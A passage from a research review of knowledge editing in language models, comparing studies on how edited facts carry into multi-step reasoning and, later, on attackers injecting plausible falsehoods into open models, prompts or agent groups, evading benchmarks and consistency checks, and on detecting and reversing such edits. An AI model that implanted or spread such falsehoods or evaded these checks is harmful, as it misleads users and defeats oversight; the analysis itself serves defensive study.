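Here $D_k$ is the $k$-th highest score among all possible next tokens. The penalty applies only while the old object scores above $D_k$, which limits how much the erasure disturbs the model. Averaged over three styles of prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions rose from 14.6% with ROME to 24.0% with KELE, and its rate of old answers fell from 18.4% to 13.0%. With chain of thought, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 43.2%. The gain in GPT-2 XL was much smaller, from 10.3% to 12.0%.

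Besides using erasure, KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J for these questions, while the ROME baseline kept its original setting of layer 5. He and colleagues' results show that the choice of layer alone can change multi-hop accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the erasure, stronger erasure kept reducing the old answers, but correct answers peaked at $k = 1$, the weakest setting that targets only the top-ranked answer. Erasing the old answer therefore seems to help up to a point.

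How much of an old fact survives an edit should depend more on how firmly the model learned it than on whether its replacement is plausible. For example, a long-serving prime minister's name may be harder to replace than an obscure official's, even if the new name is plausible.

An implausible edit may face another difficulty because it conflicts with many facts besides the one it replaces. An edit that moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing doesn't change what the model has learned about the university's buildings, its students and its place in Scottish history. Any of these could lead the model back to Glasgow during multi-step reasoning. KELE lowers the old object's score only for the edited question, so it wouldn't remove these associations. Neither team sorted its edits by plausibility or counted the conflicting facts, so this link to plausibility is also conjecture.

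An edited model may answer a multi-step question with the object of the new fact instead of completing the next step. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. He et al. found that GPT-J answered 85 two-hop questions correctly after first-step edits in layer 5, and 121 when they excluded the edited object from its possible answers. For the unedited model, excluding the intermediate answer made almost no difference (121 and 125).

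Implausible targets might cause more of this interference, but He and colleagues didn't test that.

### Written reasoning that omits the new fact

Writing out the steps should help with both problems, because the model can state the intermediate subject and then use it. It helps only if the model recalls the edited facts while reasoning. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Propagation and Pitfalls* with ReCoE, a dataset of 5,037 questions covering six kinds of reasoning. Unlike most MQuAKE questions, these often don't state which facts the answer needs.

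The table gives an example of each kind and the chain-of-thought results for Tülu 13B, a model based on Llama. Each score is the share of questions on which the model switched to the new answer, counting only those it got right before the edits. QLoRA is a memory-saving form of LoRA fine-tuning.

| Kind of reasoning | Example | New facts in the prompt | QLoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? | 71.8% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
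| Comparative | Which spirit has an alcohol content of 35% or less? | 66.3% | 30.8% | 18.7% |
| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? | 60.4% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Sorting | Sort Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle by size. | 18.6% | 14.4% | 0.6% |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces does North America have? | 25.9% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? | 25.3% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
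| Average | | 44.7% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Hua and colleagues traced the reasoning failures by checking whether each edit had taken hold, whether the facts in the written reasoning matched the edits, and whether the conclusion followed from those facts. Edits made with QLoRA usually took hold, making the false statements more probable than the true ones. The model's reasoning also stayed nearly as coherent as before. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the conclusion followed from the stated facts in 86.8% of cases, compared with 89.7% before editing. The main failure was in recall, because the facts the model used in its reasoning mostly disagreed with the edits.

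MEMIT failed differently, in that only 15.4% of its reasoning was coherent, which suggests that the edits had damaged the model's general ability to write coherently. MEMIT needs each fact as a subject, a relation and one new object, and many of ReCoE's facts fit that format poorly. One such fact is that the television personalities Lauren Conrad and Brody Jenner briefly dated in 2006.

Absurdity is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures. Hua and colleagues created false facts by swapping details between comparable things, such as two ice hockey teams' championship wins, or by changing a number to a nearby one. Most people would find these easy to believe. But ReCoE has no matching set of absurd facts, so it can't show whether plausibility would change the result.

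### Written reasoning that rejects the new fact

A model may also state the new fact and then contradict it, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call self-refutation in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. In one of their examples, a model edited to place cricket's origins in Australia begins with that claim, then explains that the game really comes from England. Their measure covers only edits that the model states at least once when asked directly, and it counts an edit as refuted if the model contradicts it in any of several test answers. Some of these tests deliberately offer both the old and the new answer.

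They ran the same methods on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits and its real changes. The table shows results for two-hop questions, with the counterfactual figure first. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: multi-hop accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: self-refutation | Qwen2.5 7B: multi-hop accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5 / 52.3 | – | 1.5 / 60.8 | – |
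| AdaLoRA | 19.8 / 84.0 | 47.3 / 16.4 | 9.0 / 76.3 | 29.2 / 20.1 |
| MEMIT | 10.3 / 53.3 | 24.2 / 6.3 | 31.3 / 70.5 | 29.4 / 9.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 / 54.8 | 29.4 / 5.4 | 31.3 / 44.3 | 30.8 / 30.1 |
| WISE | 35.0 / 67.8 | 19.3 / 9.5 | 7.8 / 55.8 | 74.5 / 33.7 |

Every method led to less self-refutation on real changes, as expected if plausibility reduces it. But the first row shows that the models already gave the new answer to more than half of the questions about real changes. Li and colleagues attribute this to contamination, and a model is unlikely to contradict a fact it learned in training.

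If the models in EditRisk-Bench started from similar levels, they already had most of their post-ROME accuracy on real changes before the edits. In Li and colleagues' tests, MEMIT's edits raised Llama's accuracy by about nine points on counterfactual questions and by one point on real changes. AlphaEdit lowered Qwen's accuracy on real changes below its unedited score. The pattern isn't uniform, since AdaLoRA raised both models' accuracy more on real changes than on counterfactual questions. High starting scores also leave less room for improvement.

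FictBio gives a better comparison because its people are invented. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce the final answers to questions that depend on each new fact, then tested it with and without written reasoning:

| Test | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| FictBio, multi-hop | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| FictBio, questions that need two or three new facts | 71.9% | 99.0% |
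| MQuAKE counterfactual, multi-hop | 89.0% | 43.6% |

Written reasoning halved accuracy on the counterfactual edits but did not reduce it on the plausible ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to implausible edits such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", because writing out the reasoning exposes the conflict with what the model had already learned. In one case, the model produced the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir born in 1871, had married the present-day Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj. It then labeled this fictional and reverted to what it had learned before the edit.

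Much of the drop seems to come from the model rejecting individual facts. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it answered 72.3% of direct questions about counterfactual edits with the new object, compared with 98.6% when it didn't. If a question depends on two edits and the model accepts each independently at that rate, it will accept both about 52% of the time.

This is the strongest evidence that plausibility affects reasoning with an edit. Truth can't explain the result, because both sets consist largely of false facts. But the sets also differ in other ways. Most FictBio questions need one edit, while the counterfactual questions need up to four, and an invented person has no earlier biography to contradict the new fact. The test with two or three new facts is probably very small, since all its published scores are consistent with three runs on 32 questions.

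The drop also varies with the model and the dataset. Accuracy on the counterfactual questions fell only from 84.8% to 78.3% in Llama 3.1 70B, which writes much shorter reasoning. On ReCoE, whose false facts are milder, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 73.6%. This smaller drop is consistent with an effect of plausibility, but ReCoE also has different kinds of questions.

Locate-and-edit methods again show no advantage for plausible facts. With written reasoning, Qwen edited with ROME gave the new object for 5.3% of direct questions about FictBio's plausible facts and 24.7% of those about MQuAKE's counterfactual ones. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also did worse on FictBio than on MQuAKE's counterfactual set. Plausibility may matter only once an editing method has made the new fact available during reasoning.

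By contrast, longer reasoning did not lead the same Qwen model to reject even the egregious facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in it. They trained the model on documents that supported each claim, while Gao and colleagues trained it only on final answers. This suggests that a model is less likely to reject an implausible fact when its training also includes support for that fact.

### Adding a story, a cause or related facts

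Gao and colleagues' full method is built around such support. Training on one new fact takes four steps:

1. Gemini 3, a Google model, writes a short news story that presents the fact and the circumstances behind it. For FictBio's invented people it also writes a biography.
2. The model that will receive the edit writes questions that combine the new fact with things it already knows.
3. A "teacher" copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
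4. A "student" copy learns to give the same answers, seeing the story only about one time in ten.

Training minimises the gap between the two copies' probabilities for each response $r$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid c, q)\;\|\;p_{\text{student}}(r \mid q)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is the story. The student can match the teacher only by storing the new fact in its own weights.

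Replacing the story with the bare fact lowered both edit success and multi-hop accuracy, on both datasets and with every training and testing method tried. The drop was largest when the student also learned from the teacher's written reasoning. A teacher that saw only the bare fact often wrote that it was following the user's wishes, "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge". The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

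The experiment doesn't isolate plausibility, because the story adds details as well as making the fact more believable. Also, the prompts with a bare fact included an instruction that the fact replaced any earlier knowledge, while the prompts with stories did not. That instruction may itself have prompted the teacher's remarks about following the user's wishes.

Li and colleagues focus on one part of a story, the cause of the change. For each edit, a language model writes a news article that invents a plausible reason for the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and move it to Rome. The article must also state the new fact clearly and reject the old one. Another model checks the article and sends it back for rewriting if it fails.

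They first tried the articles on an unedited Qwen2.5 7B, forcing each response to begin with the new answer and letting the model continue. The model contradicted that answer in 95.6% of cases without the article in the prompt, but in only 6.6% with it.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that isolated facts are incompatible with how the model reasons seems too strong. When an unedited model corrects a false sentence, its output reflects what it has learned, and the same model refuted far fewer of the edits made by MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The article also gives the answer outright, so the fall to 6.6% could come from repeating the claim as well as from explaining it.

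Their training method, CODE, provides a fairer test. It also uses a teacher that sees the article and a student that does not. When they removed the articles and trained on bare facts, the results on two-hop counterfactual questions were much worse:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: multi-hop accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: self-refutation | Qwen2.5 7B: multi-hop accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
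| With the causal article | 67.0% | 6.5% | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| With the bare fact | 14.8% | 22.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% |

The edits, questions and training stages are the same in both rows, so the gain must come from the articles. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to changing a fact's support while keeping the fact fixed. With bare facts, Qwen answered 62.0% of the questions correctly but contradicted over half of the edits somewhere in the tests, which shows that the two measures can diverge.

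It is unclear whether the cause itself matters, because the article also contains extra details and an explicit denial of the old fact. A third version could match the article's length and deny the old fact just as clearly, but give no reason for the change. If it worked as well, the benefit would come from emphasis and detail. Prompting the unedited model to rate the likelihood of the new fact after each version would show how much the article raises that fact's plausibility.

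K-Edit gives an edit another kind of support by also editing related facts. For example, if the University of Glasgow moves to Beijing, its country should change to China. These extra edits make the new fact less isolated and replace some of the old facts that contradict it. They also add training signal, and one of them may supply the link that a multi-hop question needs. A gain from K-Edit therefore doesn't show that the original edit became more plausible to the model.

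### Training the model to reason with the edit

The effects of supporting context and reasoning practice are hard to separate because Gao and colleagues' method and CODE both combine them. Gao and colleagues separated them in part by training other copies of Qwen3-32B on direct questions about each fact, with the same stories and teacher. They also varied whether the student copied only the teacher's answers or also its written reasoning. The scores below are for multi-hop questions, with written reasoning at test time.

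| Training questions | What the student copies | FictBio | MQuAKE counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers | 92.0% | 41.8% |
| Direct | Reasoning and answers | 44.4% | 60.8% |
| Multi-hop | Answers | 94.4% | 43.6% |
| Multi-hop | Reasoning and answers | 89.8% | 83.0% |

Training on direct questions with a story was enough for the plausible updates. Practice on multi-hop questions added only two points, and copying the teacher's reasoning lowered the score, apparently because the student repeated steps irrelevant to the new question. The counterfactual edits needed both multi-hop questions and written reasoning to reach 83.0%. These results suggest that reasoning practice matters most for facts the model would otherwise reject.

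Multi-hop training raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions from 36.0% to 89.0% when the model answered without written reasoning. So training on answers alone can teach a model to produce the right conclusion directly without making it use the same facts when it reasons in writing.

In CODE, the student first learns to copy the best of the teacher's worked answers. It then writes its own, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the teacher, which is given the article. Without this second stage, two-hop accuracy on counterfactual edits fell from 67.0% to 5.0% with Llama and from 75.3% to 11.0% with Qwen. *EtCon* (2025) follows a similar idea, making the edit first and then consolidating it with reasoning training.

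Consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. Qwen answered 87.8% of two-hop counterfactual questions correctly when edited with CaKE, which trains on additional multi-hop examples, and 77.3% when edited with CODE and similar additions. But the CaKE-edited model contradicted 28.6% of its edits, compared with 2.2% for CODE. After 90 edits based on real changes, CaKE also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72.0% to 39.4%, while CODE left it almost unchanged.

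### Reasoning over facts kept outside the model

Keeping new facts as text avoids the problem of layers, because the model can read them at any step. In ReCoE, putting the facts in the prompt worked about four times as well as fine-tuning them into the weights with QLoRA for the 13-billion-parameter model. This advantage grew with model size. Average accuracy with the facts in the prompt rose from 31.3% at 7 billion parameters to 54.8% at 33 billion, while QLoRA stayed between 11% and 14%.

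Even with every fact in the prompt, the largest model scored only 46.7% on aggregation and 35.1% on subtraction. It may have failed to apply the false facts, or it may have miscalculated. Running the same test with true facts in the prompt would distinguish these explanations.

External stores can also replace the model's answers with stored ones, as GWalk does. Gao and colleagues scored 83.0% on counterfactual questions, compared with GWalk's best score of 71%. But they used a much larger model and removed illogical edits and questions that the unedited model couldn't answer, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

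Stores take much less computation to update, since adding a fact means adding a line of text. By contrast, CODE needed 569 seconds of training for a single edit to Qwen2.5 7B on one consumer graphics card, and 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90, the largest batch Li and colleagues tried.

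## Plausible falsehoods in deliberate manipulation

Someone who edits a model to spread a falsehood wants much the same result as a researcher does. The model should state the claim when asked, use it in its reasoning, and otherwise behave as before. Security researchers have measured all three, but mostly with claims that are easy to recognise as false or with false facts that they didn't sort by plausibility. A careful manipulator would choose more believable lies, which a model's own checks are least likely to catch.

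### Who could inject a fact

| Who | What they can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who alters an open model and redistributes it | The weights | Only people who use that copy get the false fact |
| Someone who controls text that a model reads, such as stored documents or other agents' messages | The prompt | The effect usually ends when the text leaves the prompt |
| Someone who controls part of the text that a model trains on | The weights, indirectly | The developer runs the training, and other text may contradict the claim |

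*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on the first route, because people already adapt open models and share them on sites such as Hugging Face. The attacker that Mao and colleagues describe can use either of the first two routes. Neither study tests the third. The closest evidence on it comes from SDF, where the researchers controlled the whole training run.

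### Uptake and spread in EditRisk-Bench

EditRisk-Bench covers biased statements and unsafe behaviour as well as false facts. For the false facts, Mao and colleagues tested five open models before and after editing. These are the averages over the five:

| Method | Edit success on single facts | Locality | Multi-hop accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.0% | 51.8% | 18.3% → 20.6% |
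| MEMIT | 79.4% | 52.7% | 17.0% → 17.7% |
| IKE | 79.0% | 51.1% | 17.2% → 38.0% |
| WISE | 93.6% | 99.8% | 17.2% → 31.1% |

The unedited models already scored 21.5% on the single facts, which again suggests lenient scoring, but the rise after editing is too large for that to matter much. All four methods usually got the models to state the falsehood. A fifth method, Knowledge Neurons, which changes individual neurons, slightly lowered the score on every model.

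The falsehoods affected reasoning much less. ROME and MEMIT hardly changed the multi-hop answers. WISE did better on average, but its gains ranged from 35 points on Llama 3 to half a point on Llama 2.

Mao and colleagues write that in-context methods consistently beat weight editing on edit success. That holds only if WISE is counted as an in-context method, which it is not. IKE, which does work through the prompt, scored below ROME on four of the five models.

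They also supplied false facts as text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. With IKE, these models stated the new fact in 87% to 93% of cases but answered only 27% to 29% of multi-hop questions as the edits implied. PokeMQA, which splits a question into steps and looks up the edits for each, raised the multi-hop score to between 63% and 70%. PokeMQA's score fell to between 43% and 46% when the edits for all 3,000 questions were loaded.

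Mao and colleagues conclude that stronger models can be at least as vulnerable as weaker ones. "Vulnerable" is debatable, because users generally want a model to prefer a current statement in its prompt to an outdated memory. To reach PokeMQA's scores, an attacker would also need to control the program that splits up the questions, which is much more than controlling a document.

### Familiar subjects and believable claims

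Mao and colleagues report that commonsense misinformation, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", is easier to inject into a model than long-tail misinformation, which concerns obscure technical subjects. They say this is because claims that agree with what a model has already learned are easier to inject. But they define commonsense misinformation as claims that contradict widely known facts, so by that reasoning it should be harder to inject.

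Chen and colleagues give figures for the same comparison, using 100 claims of each kind, with the long-tail ones drawn from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics. They injected the claims into five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using ROME, fine-tuning and a simple in-context method. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's answer matched the false target. The table shows averages over the fifteen pairings of model and method, with the gain over the unedited model in brackets.

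| Question | Commonsense | Long-tail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("What do vaccines contain?") | 75% (+73) | 68% (+67) |
| Rephrased | 57% (+50) | 56% (+55) |
| Subject under another name ("What do immunizations contain?") | 61% (+59) | 34% (+32) |

On direct questions, the commonsense claims did better than the long-tail claims in only nine of the fifteen pairings, and Llama 3 accounts for more than two thirds of the average gap. Without Llama 3, the average scores are 73% for commonsense claims and 70% for long-tail claims. On rephrased questions, the long-tail claims gained more.

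Some of the rephrased questions are also faulty. One asks, "What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?" A model can truthfully answer "microchips", because some people claim that. Before editing, Llama 3 gave the false target for 10% of the rephrased commonsense questions and 1% of the direct ones, and wording like this may partly explain the difference.

The only large difference appears when the question gives the subject another name. To pass, a model has to connect the two names, which is easy for vaccines and "immunizations" but harder for osteoblasts and "bone-forming cells", or for cytoplasm and "cell gel". One question replaces "tachyons" with "hypothetical particles", even though tachyons are only one kind of hypothetical particle. The difference therefore seems to reflect how well a model knows the subject, and how good the alternative names are, more than how believable the claim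 is.

Familiarity with the claim could also matter. Many of the commonsense falsehoods are well-known rumours, such as the claim that 5G causes coronavirus. After the vaccine edit, Llama 3 answered "Microchips, RFID, and tracking devices", adding details presumably learned from text about the rumour. A rumour may appear many times in a model's training data, often alongside a denial, so the model could predict the wording easily while still treating the claim as false.

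The long-tail claims are hard to rate for plausibility. "Osteoblasts impede myelination" means that bone-building cells interfere with the insulation of nerves, and few people without training in biology could judge how likely that is. Several of these claims also have no obvious true answer to replace, such as the one that answers "What do ribosomes decompose?"

A test that separated familiarity from plausibility would need four kinds of false claim:

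| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar subject** | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1891 (it was 1889) | The Eiffel Tower is made of glass |
| **Obscure subject** | Ovda Regio is a region of Titan (it is on Venus) | Ovda Regio is a kind of soup |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of plausibility, and comparing the rows would show the effect of familiarity. Chen and colleagues compare claims close to those in the bottom row with a mixture of claims from the top row.

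Their test also told the models to answer with a single word or short phrase, which left little room to reject the false facts. Gao and colleagues found that written reasoning led Qwen to reject counterfactual edits. The 75% score on blunt falsehoods may therefore overstate how well they would survive in a longer answer, where the score for plausible falsehoods might drop less.

### A falsehood passed from one agent to others

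*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies whether one altered model can persuade unaltered ones. In the simulation, five agents with randomly assigned personalities discuss a factual question for three rounds. The attacker alters one agent beforehand but can't change any agent's instructions. The alteration includes editing the fact with ROME and training the agent to be more inclined to support its answers with evidence, even if it has to invent some.

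They used 1,000 false facts from each of CounterFact and zsRE, and had GPT-4 write a "toxic" version of each set, in which the new answers are malicious. For example, the racing driver Bernard Rubin's cause of death is stomach cancer in the ordinary false version and a drug overdose in the toxic one.

Before the group simulation, they gave single unaltered models the false answer in the prompt, with or without invented evidence. The table shows how often models gave the false answer, averaged over Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B:

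| False facts | Bare answer in the prompt | With evidence the model invented | Unaltered agents after the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 73% | 91% | 44% |
| zsRE | 83% | 91% | 35% |
| Toxic CounterFact | 55% | 79% | 16% |
| Toxic zsRE | 54% | 63% | 10% |

Invented evidence raised acceptance in all four sets. This fits the earlier finding that a supporting story helps an edit, and it means an attacker can make a claim more believable without changing it.

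The toxic falsehoods spread far less. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, but many toxic versions may also be less plausible. One changes the sport that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays to "beggar", which isn't a sport. The overdose claim, however, is about as believable as the one about cancer. Without a plausibility rating for each target, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from toxicity.

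Much of the loss happened in the altered agent. When Vicuna answered alone after its edit, it gave the false CounterFact answer in 98.6% of cases and the toxic one in 97.0%. After the discussion, the altered agent still gave the ordinary falsehood in 62.7% of cases but the toxic one in only 24.7%. The other agents' replies had apparently led it to drop many of its false answers, more often the toxic ones. Averaged over all the models and datasets, the unaltered agents adopted ordinary falsehoods about 68% as often as the altered agent still gave them, and toxic ones about 63% as often. So when the altered agent kept giving a false answer, toxicity made little difference to how often the other agents adopted it.

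Group size also affected how far false answers spread. With Vicuna and CounterFact, 46% of unaltered agents took up the false answer in one-to-one conversations, compared with 29% in groups of ten. Falsehoods could also persist after the conversation. When unaltered agents later answered with up to ten passages from stored transcripts in their prompts, they gave the ordinary falsehoods in 26% to 51% of cases and the toxic ones in 4% to 21%.

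In this simulation, the agents had no search tools and had to discuss the fact that the attacker had changed. An agent that could look up Kenny Lofton would presumably be harder to persuade.

### Damage that general tests would miss

To measure stealth, Chen and colleagues injected one piece of misinformation at a time into Llama 3 8B and reran four general tests. With ROME, averaged over five edits, the scores hardly moved:

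| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 35.8% | 35.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Edits that corrected a model's mistakes had similarly small effects, so these tests can't distinguish a malicious edit from a useful one. Mao and colleagues report similar results for Llama 3, which also scored 99.6% on GSM8K before editing.

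That starting score can't be an accurate measure of mathematical ability. Meta, which developed the model, reports 79.6% for it on GSM8K when the prompt includes eight worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues told it to reply in numerals without additional context, which should make the problems harder. The discrepancy is even larger for Llama 2 7B, which scores 92.3% before editing in EditRisk-Bench and 25.7% in Meta's figures. Perhaps the scoring accepted almost any number, or the problems were unusually easy. Either way, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the edited model can still reason.

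The two studies are also not fully independent. EditRisk-Bench's Llama 3 results for biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations, although the two papers give different scores for the unedited model.

Ju and colleagues provide better evidence, using MMLU. Llama 3 scored 66.6% both before and after the full alteration, close to the 68.4% that Meta reports for the unedited model. Vicuna's score didn't change either. Gemma's result is uninformative because its starting score of 13.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A single edit probably leaves general ability almost intact.

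But it can also damage many nearby facts. In EditRisk-Bench, ROME and MEMIT left only about half of the answers in the locality test unchanged. This is a serious flaw for an attacker who wants no visible damage, but a defender would notice it only by asking about the right subjects. WISE avoids this damage, but anyone who inspects the model's structure could see the parts it adds.

A fairness test may also reveal biased edits. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to inject a single stereotyped sentence about gender into Llama 3, the model gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well. This is a harm, as they say, but it also makes the edit easier to detect. The size of the effect is uncertain because each category had only about 25 questions and the results varied widely between injected sentences.

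### Finding and reversing edits

One way to find edits is to train a classifier on a model's outputs and internal activations. Mao and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL and detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. For IKE edits, the output probabilities were enough. However, the classifier needs training examples from each editing method and works poorly on methods it wasn't trained on. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, reports the same weakness for editors that learn to make edits, such as MEND, especially when the test facts differ from the classifier's training facts.

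*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) introduces EditScope, a method that infers the inserted object from the edited weights alone, without a list of suspect facts. Its accuracy is above 88% on several models. For example, if someone edited a model to change the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, EditScope should recover "Friedrich Merz" without the question or the original model.

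This approach doesn't depend on whether the new fact is believable. Plausible edits might leave a fainter trace because their targets may need a smaller change to the weights, but that is a guess. EditScope also can't determine whether an edit is malicious. The Merz edit, for example, is a correct update, but someone would have to check the news to know that.

Anyone who has the original weights can more simply compare them with the redistributed model's weights. A ROME edit changes one matrix, and the difference has rank one, which ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce. The comparison works less well when the redistributed model has also had legitimate further training, because then many weights differ.

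Mao and colleagues call edits to the weights difficult to revert without the original model, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* had already proposed a way to do it from the edited weights. The method splits an edited weight matrix into a sum of simple components ordered by size, then rebuilds the matrix from the smaller ones, on the assumption that the edit is mostly in the largest.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reverses chosen edits and keeps the rest, because reversing every edit would remove useful updates along with harmful ones. It reports success across several models and editing methods, but still describes returning to the original state as a hard problem. The method needs someone to decide which edits are harmful.

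The obvious remedy for false facts supplied in the prompt is to delete them, but a user may not know they are there. *Position* describes a defence that adds specially trained tokens to recover the model's original answers, but it works only on in-context edits and requires changes to the model. Prompt-based reversal in EditRisk-Bench recovered some answers, mostly on larger models, but the results were unstable.

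### Why plausible lies are harder to catch

Many defences ask, in one way or another, whether a claim fits with everything else the model has learned. Such a check measures plausibility, which limits what it can do. Suppose it gives each new claim a plausibility score $q$ and flags claims on that basis alone. Then for any given score,

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{false}, q) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{true}, q)$$

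If a developer sets a plausibility check to flag 5% of real updates, it will also flag only 5% of falsehoods with the same range of plausibility. A stricter check would catch more falsehoods but also block more surprising truths, such as the fall of the Assad government. The attacker has the advantage of being able to choose a claim they expect the check to accept.

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the models' own scrutiny and a trained probe both exposed absurd implanted facts more reliably than plausible ones. Better reasoning won't necessarily help a model detect plausible falsehoods, because it can only reason from what it has learned, and plausible falsehoods contradict little of that.

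Ju and colleagues suggest two defences for groups of agents. The first is to instruct agents to compare new claims with established facts. This is a consistency check, so the equation applies to it. The equation does not apply to the second, a "guardian" agent that looks claims up in a trusted database, because this agent has information that the others lack. It could therefore catch a plausible lie about a recorded fact. Tracing an edit in the weights and comparing files with the original also use information beyond the claim's plausibility.

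An attacker who needs a plausible claim has to stay close to statements to which the model already assigns high probability, which rules out most conspiracy theories. The attacker can still insert a wrong date, a wrong vote count or a slightly wrong figure in medical advice, and some errors of that kind could do real harm.

### Reasons for caution about the threat

These experiments assume that the attacker has a lot of access to the model. Someone who can edit a model's weights could also retrain it in cruder ways, and someone who controls its prompt can instruct it to lie. An outsider can influence a model that a company runs on its own servers only by getting text into its prompts or training data. Even SDF usually took thousands of documents per false fact. An attacker who planted text on the web would have no control over how much of it reached the model or what other text the model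 received.

Edits may also be less durable than their success rates suggest. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial if the model passes the usual tests but still tends to give the original fact in response to other prompts. Plain fine-tuning of Llama 3 had a 100% edit success rate, but the edited model scored between 29% and 52% on two measures of superficiality, depending on the type of prompt. MEND's edits scored between 34% and 40%.

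The weak multi-hop results for ROME and MEMIT are reassuring because a false fact that rarely affects other answers can do less harm. The results may not apply to an attacker who trains the model on supporting documents, since plausible falsehoods inserted with SDF affected other answers much more.

Hardly any of these tests compared blunt falsehoods with plausible ones. EditRisk-Bench comes closest with its temporal edits, but those insert true facts. The security studies therefore show that small open models will take in false facts, including rather absurd ones, but not how much more an attacker would gain by choosing a believable one.

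### Useful falsehoods

Developers can also use the same techniques to correct outdated answers or reduce bias and toxic output, and Wang, Griffin and colleagues propose using SDF to overwrite hazardous knowledge with harmless false information. A plausible falsehood suits this purpose because the model is less likely to reject it when it reasons, and a would-be misuser is less likely to notice that the answer is wrong. But legitimate researchers might not notice either, so a developer who did this would need to control who gets the altered model and keep a record of what is false in it.
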